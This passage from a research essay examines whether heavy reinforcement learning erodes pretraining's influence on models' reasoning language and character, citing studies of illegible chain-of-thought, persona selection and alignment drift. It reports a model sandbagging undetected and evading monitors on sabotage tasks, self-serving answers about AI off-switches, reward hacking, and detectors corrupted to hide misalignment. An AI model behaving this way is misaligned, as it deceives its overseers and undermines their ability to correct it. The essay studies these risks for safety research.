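The comparison also can't show how much of the gap in legibility comes from reinforcement learning moving the models away from human language and how much from supervised fine-tuning moving them towards it. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on readable worked solutions, which could have made them more legible than they were at the start. In that case, there would be a gap even if reinforcement learning had left the language unchanged. Measuring the base models' legibility in the same way would help to settle this.

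The evidence for the explanation is weaker still. Only one of the three models, Qwen, had an easy task, and it differs from the others in many other ways. Llama's rise from a combined 8% to 23% does not show that it discovered anything new, because Sullivan and Koller did not measure what the base model could solve in many attempts. As the pass@k dispute showed, a gain of this size can come from amplifying what the base model could already do.

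Sullivan and Koller conclude from the second legibility test that each run developed its own way of writing. If so, a model might be unable to monitor the reasoning of another model trained on the same data. But the other runs could also have had difficulty because the reasoning became harder for every reader. A stronger test would check whether each run understands its own reasoning better than the other runs do.

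### Following the wording through a run

Sullivan and Koller did not track legibility during training, and their reinforcement learning runs made at most two passes through the data, so their results can't show whether longer training causes more language drift. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, a project from a research programme's autumn 2025 cohort, tracked wording while training 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO. DeepSeek had distilled these models from R1.

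The researchers varied the sampling temperature; higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of 1.5 with an entropy bonus, the smaller model produced more and more strange tokens as it trained on GSM8K, while its accuracy rose or held steady. At 1.3, or without the bonus, it produced few or no strange tokens. In a longer run on about 64,000 harder problems, a model trained at 1.5 eventually used some illegible language even when the researchers sampled from it at the normal temperature of 1.

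This links language drift to the length of training, but only under conditions that developers would not normally use. The strange tokens also had no apparent function. Coherent reasoning continued between them, and the model seemed to have learned to ignore them.

Runs with different seeds produced several of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", while Sullivan and Koller found that separate runs diverge. Sampling at high temperature may repeatedly draw the same unlikely tokens from the starting model, whereas chance plays a larger role in which ones appear under ordinary sampling.

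The researchers also reversed the KL penalty, so that the model was rewarded for moving away from its reference. The model often solved the problem in clear language and then filled the rest of its answer with hundreds of repeated or random symbols. These symbols increased the divergence without disturbing the reasoning that earned the task reward. A large KL divergence can therefore coexist with reasoning that is easy to follow.

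When the researchers rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model for keeping its answers close to a very small token budget, it mostly stopped doing useful calculation and guessed. They found no good examples of reasoning that was compressed and illegible but still worked.

They do think that a longer run might teach a model to use strange tokens it already produces. One commenter on the project expects this by default, because a model that already produces gibberish should earn more reward by sometimes using it meaningfully than by never doing so. The filler would first become common by accident and then acquire a function. No run in the project went that far.

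### Illegible reasoning in frontier models

Most of the published evidence on large models comes from finished systems. When METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it found lines such as "Ear illusions." in the model's reasoning, between ordinary remarks about writing code. This language is much stranger than anything in the small-model experiments, but an excerpt from a finished model can't show when in training the habit arose.

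The next model METR examined was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is newer and slightly more capable than GPT-5. METR notes limited evidence that it used fewer of these strange phrases than GPT-5 did. Two models with undisclosed training lengths aren't enough to establish a trend in either direction.

Jose (2025) reported that several reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages and that removing these passages lowers their performance. This would suggest that models can find meaning in text that people can't read, but part of the result came from faulty hosting. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist used Jose's code to repeat the test of DeepSeek-R1 on 100 difficult science questions through a different hosting company.

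| DeepSeek-R1 | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers scoring 7 or more for illegibility | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

The severe illegibility disappeared with the second host, and accuracy rose. On the questions with the least legible original reasoning, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second host's. The original host had probably set up the model badly. Reinforcement learning can't explain the difference, because both hosts served the same trained model.

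Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper did not support some of its claims. He is still interested in the evidence that models make some use of illegible text, since an illegible passage could be better than no reasoning but worse than a clear passage. Other researchers have had trouble finding the phenomenon in open models. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes failed attempts to reproduce it and the limits of using a language model to judge legibility.

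OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a different problem in GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, whose written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. It also sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

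A model can leave out its real reasons while writing normal English, so none of this requires language drift. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the overview does not link them to the length of reinforcement learning.

Architecture is another possible cause. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing anything down. The experts in the article feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

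### Where the goblins came from

The clearest account of a verbal habit growing during a frontier model's training is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT's other responses.

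OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained creature words with outputs on the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with creature words. So the reward directly supported the model's mentions of goblins, unlike drift in unscored reasoning, although no one at OpenAI had intended it. The mentions of goblins show how a slight preference in a reward can add up over a run.

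The habit also spread to responses that this reward never scored. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The idealised update would produce this result if it added the same amount to a rare word's log-odds in both settings, since that would multiply the word's probability by about the same factor in each. A word that is 78 times as common in one setting would become more frequent in both while staying about 78 times as common in the first.

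This evidence does tie a change in language to the progress of training, at least for single words in otherwise clear answers. It also shows how a habit can pass from one model to the next. OpenAI used some model-written outputs for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creature words and filtered them out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them.

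## Whether more reinforcement learning weakens the pull of pretraining

The goblin habit came from one of many rewards, in models that still write and reason much like people. Developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. If pretraining loses influence as that spending grows, short runs on small models are a poor guide to frontier systems.

### How much reinforcement learning models receive

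At the end of 2024, a model could get very little reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU hours for pretraining and 5,000 for all of post-training, which includes both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 5,000 hours presumably exclude the training of DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3.

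By July 2025, xAI had by its own account spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* took this as a sign of a wider shift. The clearest figures for 2026 come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models for it. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the model received 20 times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. For the next generation, *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of compute went into "additional training and RL".

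| Model | Compute after pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | All post-training: 0.2% of pretraining GPU hours | Disclosed |
| OpenAI's first reasoning models, 2024 | Reinforcement learning: about 1% of pretraining | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Reinforcement learning: about equal to pretraining | Read from a company chart |
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, October 2025 | Reinforcement learning: probably near pretraining but below it | Outside estimate |
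| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | All post-training: more than pretraining | Disclosed |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | Additional training and reinforcement learning: 85% of the total | Disclosed, without a split |

If the other 15% of Composer 2.5's compute went to pretraining its open base model, Kimi K2.5, then the later training used 5.7 times as much compute as pretraining. But some of that later training was probably further next-token prediction on code, as it was for Composer 2, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is unknown.

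Equal GPU time also doesn't mean equal computation, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text token by token, which leaves chips partly idle. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, equal GPU time would mean half as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

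### What more compute buys

OpenAI's launch charts for o1 and o3, its early reasoning models, plot accuracy on an AIME benchmark against reinforcement learning compute. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as compute grew 10,000-fold, or roughly 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase. It is unclear whether newer models follow the same curve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that data on such scaling are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more compute-efficient since o3.

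A curve like this shows how reward changes with compute, but not how far the policy moved. The earlier formula for minimum drift implies that raising accuracy from 26% to 88% requires only 0.85 nats if every problem improves equally. The minimum is higher if some problems go from almost never solved to almost always solved, and the average accuracy doesn't show which case occurred.

Researchers have also asked how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget among training stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula that predicts reward from model size and the compute used for pretraining and reinforcement learning. When compute is divided to get the highest reward, the share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited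 Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model and finds that pretraining should get the largest share, while the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the total budget grows.

Neither result supports a simple forecast that reinforcement learning will take up most of the compute budget. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger than those used to fit the law. Both results also assume that one developer supplies the compute for every stage. Cursor started from a model that another company had pretrained and released, so it had good reason to spend nearly all of its compute on later training.

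### How much a reward can teach

Compute is a poor measure of how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each influence a model, because they get very different amounts of information from the same compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

In pretraining, the correct answer for each prediction is the token that actually came next. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces that to about 11, and a well-trained model predicts text well enough that each token adds only about 3 bits of new information. Ord checks the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, assuming roughly 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, the model can store 3 bits per training token.

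In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong check, a whole rollout brings at most one bit. If the success rate is *p*, the expected information is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which equals 1 bit at a success rate of 50% and only 0.08 bits at 99% or 1%. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore yields less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent's rollout of a million tokens less than a millionth of a bit. Ord puts the loss in information per hour of training at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

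A cruder count supports the same conclusion. Pretraining scores every token, while reinforcement learning might score one answer per thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning would therefore have to account for 99.9% of all training tokens to produce as many scores as pretraining. By this count, a model trained with equal compute on each is still overwhelmingly a product of pretraining.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, rather than measurements of what it does learn. He adds that a reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more valuable than others, since knowing whether a program works matters more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty message-board comment.

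Another reply is that a single reward still changes the probability of every token in the rollout. When GRPO picks out the one correct answer among eight, the choice carries at most 3 bits, but the gradient then reinforces all 10,000 tokens of that answer. The policy has already generated the answer's content and the reward only has to select it, so a little information can reorganize a lot of existing knowledge.

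The distance a policy drifts from its base model is different from the amount of information it receives in training. Singling out a one-in-a-million strategy takes 20 bits of information, and adopting it puts the policy 13.8 nats (also 20 bits) from the base model on every prompt where the strategy applies. At one bit per rollout, a run with 1,000 updates of 768 rollouts receives at most 768,000 bits, or 96 kilobytes. That is far less than a pretraining corpus contains, but more than enough to change a few general strategies. Noise can also move the policy without providing any information.

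The same formula shows why intermediate tasks matter so much. When a strategy succeeds once in a million rollouts, each rollout provides about 0.00002 bits on average. When the next behaviour to be learned succeeds once in a hundred, each provides 0.08 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Over a long run, a model can therefore learn far more from the same number of rollouts if each task prepares it for a slightly harder one.

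Ord suspects that reinforcement learning succeeds by teaching narrow abilities in great depth, and that its drawback will be a lack of breadth. If he is right, a heavily trained model could differ greatly from its base model in programming but hardly at all in the thousands of areas where it wasn't trained.

### The persona selection model

Some researchers think pretraining also keeps its influence because it supplies the character that post-training refines. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, describes this view. On this view, a model learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters in pretraining because it has to predict text by them. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

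The best evidence comes from training that generalizes in unexpected ways. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm humans, even though the training data contain no such wish. The effect disappears when the same examples include a request for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would produce each answer. Someone who secretly adds security holes to a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is just following instructions.

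Internal measurements are fairly consistent with this. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into features, many of which stand for recognisable concepts. Autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually transfer well to its post-trained version. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. They also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards the carried-over features.

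They give two reasons to expect this pattern. Post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, and reusing an existing character is an easy way for a network to fit the training data. They describe conflicting results on the first point. Models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

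The strictest version of the view treats fine-tuning as conditioning, with each training episode serving as evidence about who is speaking:

$$P(\text{character}\mid\text{episodes})\propto P(\text{character})\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{character})$$

This has the same form as the idealised update. If a one-in-a-million character is 1% likelier than the usual one to produce each rewarded answer, the two become equally probable after about 1,390 episodes. So even if post-training only selects characters from pretraining, enough of it can select a very unlikely one. Pretraining determines which characters are available, but its influence over which one is selected weakens with every episode that favours a character other than the usual one.

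Marks and colleagues don't claim that the persona model is complete, and one of their experiments shows its limits. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. Although the model was continuing the user's words rather than speaking as the Assistant, in their example it gave the preferred outcome a probability of 88% and the other 1%. The underlying pretrained model typically gave each about 50%. Post-training had therefore changed predictions well outside the Assistant's own responses. This could mean that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, or that the network itself has acquired preferences.

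They expect the first of their two reasons to weaken with scale, because much more post-training gives a network more opportunity to learn agency that doesn't come from any character. The second is harder to predict. It should hold as long as a human-like character can do the tasks, but it might fail for work that no person does, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. They also say the view did not "intuitively" become less useful to them during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This is a judgement by people who work with these models every day, not a measurement, and they say they are uncertain about what comes next.

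### Distorted, broken or extended

Some forecasters expect heavy training on long tasks to gradually distort the Assistant rather than replace it, and more so as this training overtakes pretraining in compute. Training could change what the model takes words to mean. A model that learned to be honest might come to treat a convenient overstatement as honest enough, because a stricter reading earns less reward. Training could also turn subgoals into habits. At first, a model might gather resources because it reasons that doing so helps the user. That reasoning uses tokens, so training may remove it and leave the habit. The resulting character would still derive from the Assistant, but it might no longer resemble anyone in the pretraining data.

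This account fits the stepping-stone argument well because it describes a chain of small changes that each earn reward. Its weak point is the assumption that the distortions earn reward. A distorted idea of honesty spreads only if the graders miss it often enough, and how often they miss it depends on the training tasks, not on the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning.

Sceptics reply that pretraining's influence is still obvious. Models reason in sentences, at worst odd ones, and their reasoning is still very far from strings of arbitrary symbols. The sceptics also cite results like those of Yue and colleagues, in which base models could already solve the problems that the trained models solved, though they concede that these studies didn't use the latest frontier models.

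Readable reasoning is weak evidence that a policy has stayed close to its base model, though, as the experiment with the reversed KL penalty showed. A policy can reason in good English while carrying out a strategy its base model would never have tried. A resemblance doesn't prove that pretraining caused it either, as AlphaZero's human-like chess openings showed.

Others think the persona model no longer holds at all after strong reinforcement learning. They argue that training rewards whatever works, whether or not any character would do it, and they take illegible reasoning as the sign that this has begun. As discussed in the previous section, that evidence is thin in open models and hard to interpret in closed ones. It may also be irrelevant to the persona model. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether a network treats its written reasoning as something the Assistant says or as scratch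 work that helps to produce the Assistant's answer. If it is scratch work, the reasoning could become gibberish while the Assistant stayed the same.

In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock accepts the persona model but is still pessimistic. He imagines a robot that has to make coffee with a baby in its path. A kind character makes the robot less likely to think of kicking the baby aside, and leads it to reject the option if it does come up. Reinforcement learning improves how the robot proposes and chooses options, but it does so for success at the task. In situations beyond anything in the pretraining data, the system has no examples of what a kind character would do, so it has to extend the character itself. Bostock expects training on programming and mathematics to extend it differently from the way a person's character develops as they grow up.

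One commenter on the essay objects that nothing sudden happens at the edge of human experience. The commenter argues that training strengthens certain motives throughout, and that these should mostly persist as the system becomes more capable. The commenter worries more about a character that only pretends to have good motives until it has power. Another commenter points out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would face the same difficulty, since they have no superintelligent role models either.

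Bostock and the first commenter disagree about whether old motives determine behaviour in new situations. Evidence from present systems can't settle this, but it can show whether motives stay stable while abilities change.

### Abilities and character can drift separately

RLVR rewards correct answers, so it trains ability directly and trains character only where a trait affects the score. A model could become far better at programming while keeping the same manners, scruples and aims. Its character could also change with hardly any change in ability, as happened in the insecure-code experiments.

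Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine what they call the *alignment drift hypothesis*, which holds that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. They compare alignment to a warm pot in a cold room because both are very specific arrangements that random changes should tend to undo. Under the hypothesis, a fixed test also becomes less effective as the system comes to exploit the test's flaws.

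They then point out that misalignment that passes every test is also a very specific arrangement, so there is no evident reason for random change to produce it. The hypothesis depends on an asymmetry, for instance that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. They know of no test of that claim.

Their first toy model follows a population of 10,000 agents, each with its own probability of drifting and its own chance of evading detection. Developers remove the agents they catch. Alignment falls only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, because fast drifters get caught early. By step *n*, most of the agents left drift at a rate of about 1/*n* or less, and

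$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n\approx\ln n+0.58$$

The population therefore loses as much alignment between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as it did between steps 100 and 1,000. If instead every agent had a fixed 0.1% chance of drifting at each step, and nobody caught the ones that drifted, 37% would still be aligned after 1,000 steps and almost none after 10,000. The slow decline depends on starting with many very stable agents. With fewer of them, hidden misalignment builds up before selection takes effect.

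The second toy model is closer to reinforcement learning because it uses gradient descent. A detector produces a misalignment score, and training lowers that score. It can do this by making the system more aligned or by making the detector more lenient, and each correction does some of both. In the simplest version, where the score is true misalignment minus the detector's bias, the gradient is equally large for both. Small random shifts towards misalignment then accumulate while the detector's growing bias hides them. A modest penalty for corrupting the detector is enough to stop this, and such a penalty might arise naturally if the detector relies on representations that the model needs for its tasks.

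Clymer and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on the simpler claim that systems drift when nobody selects for alignment. They fine-tuned two models and tested them on emails that offered a choice between acting properly and protecting themselves. One email was a request for technical advice on a law requiring off-switches for AI, and the self-serving answer was to exaggerate the dangers. A 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The researchers call the results mixed and inconclusive, and they guess that the hypothesis is either inaccurate or unimportant in practice. They note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training in harmlessness or honesty, yet its reasoning appeared mostly benign.

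A commenter distinguishes random damage to fine-tuning from the effects of rewarding task completion. Random damage should move a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, which is more incoherent than malicious. Rewarding task completion can produce coherent bad behaviour, because the training target is something other than alignment. Steps in a consistent direction add up much faster than random ones, so over a long run a small but steady incentive to cheat should worry developers more than noise.

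### Training character on purpose

A consistent reward can also strengthen good traits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small amount of this material into an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run and compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and amount of reinforcement learning compute.

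The trained model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks covering deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and other problems. If each benchmark were a fair coin flip, 44 or more wins would occur less than once in a million times. The real odds are less extreme because the benchmarks overlap in what they measure, and the count doesn't measure the size of the gains. The gains are still impressively broad. Training on health conversations alone reduced reward hacking and deception outside health, and training with no health or science material improved answers about health.

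Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the effect. Prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful persona did less damage to the trained model than to the comparison model, while prompts that asked for more helpful answers worked equally well on both. In a second test, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The model with beneficial training held up somewhat better than the comparison model on health, and far better on alignment tests unrelated to health. But they acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection, because the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning.

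The study has evidence for both sides. Traits spread from health to unrelated areas, as expected if training selects a whole character. But the resulting character was also harder to change with a prompt, so reinforcement learning had done more than a prompt could undo. These results weaken the case that more reinforcement learning must erode good character, since the effect depends on what the reward favours. Because the training mixture included the beneficial material, the study doesn't show whether the traits would survive a long run that rewarded only task success.

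### What a longer run should reveal

The positions have different implications for a series of checkpoints from a single run. The table compares two measurements: how many internal features the policy still shares with its pretrained model, and how the policy behaves on prompts unlike its training tasks.

| Position | Shared features as training continues | Behaviour on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|
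| Persona selection survives scale | Stay close to 100% | Settles early on a recognisable type of person |
| Long-task training distorts the persona | Mostly stay, but concepts such as honesty apply to different cases | Shifts gradually, most in traits that affect reward |
| Strong reinforcement learning breaks the persona | Fall, perhaps after a threshold | Stops fitting any human type |
| Training extends the persona in unhuman ways | New features appear for concepts missing from the pretraining data | Looks normal until tasks exceed human experience |
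| Alignment drifts | No clear prediction | Worsens slowly where tests are blind |

Existing results cover only parts of this question. The feature comparisons and the coin-flip experiment each compare a finished model with its pretrained version, so they don't show how the model changed during training. OpenAI's study compares two models after training. Clymer and colleagues followed a trait as training progressed, but briefly and without a clear answer. OpenAI's audit of goblins tracked single words through a run. The KL charts from long runs measure how far a model has moved from its reference but not what changed, and resetting the reference can hide how far it has moved in total.

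Some companies could measure the intermediate stages using checkpoints they may already have. Composer 1 and 1.5 share a pretrained model and differ 20-fold in the amount of reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI has a sequence of models from one base with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. Running the coin-flip test on each model would show whether preferences outside the Assistant's lines appear early and level off, or keep growing with reinforcement learning compute.
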